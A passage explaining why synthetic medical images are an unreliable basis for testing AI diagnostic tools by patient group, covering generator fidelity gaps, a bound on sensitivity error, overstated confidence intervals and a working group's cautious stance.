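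The quality of generated images also varies between patient groups. Li and colleagues measured how far the generated images were from real ones in each group. The distances differed between groups for every generator, though the differences were smallest for FairGen. If a platform tested AI on such images, it could report a performance gap between men and women that was caused by the generator.

The difficulty is greatest for the groups that need synthetic images most. Suppose a generator has seen ten women over 80 from Ghana with the finding. It can vary those ten, or borrow features from younger women and from other countries, but it can't know what the eleventh would have looked like. An AI's sensitivity is the probability that an image from a sick patient falls among those it calls positive, so

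$$|S_{\text{real}} - S_{\text{synthetic}}| \le d$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that real and generated images fall in any given set. Producing more images doesn't reduce $d$, and ten patients are far too few to estimate it.

If a test set includes only ten real cases from women and the AI detects eight of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity in women runs from 49% to 94%. If testers then generate 10,000 synthetic images from those ten women and the AI detects 80% of them, the calculated interval narrows to between 79% and 81%. This overstates the certainty of the result, because the images still come from only ten patients.

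At the Singapore meeting, the working group on data agreed to treat synthetic data cautiously and to attach a description of how the images were made. The platform could still use synthetic images to help companies check that their software runs properly before the real test.
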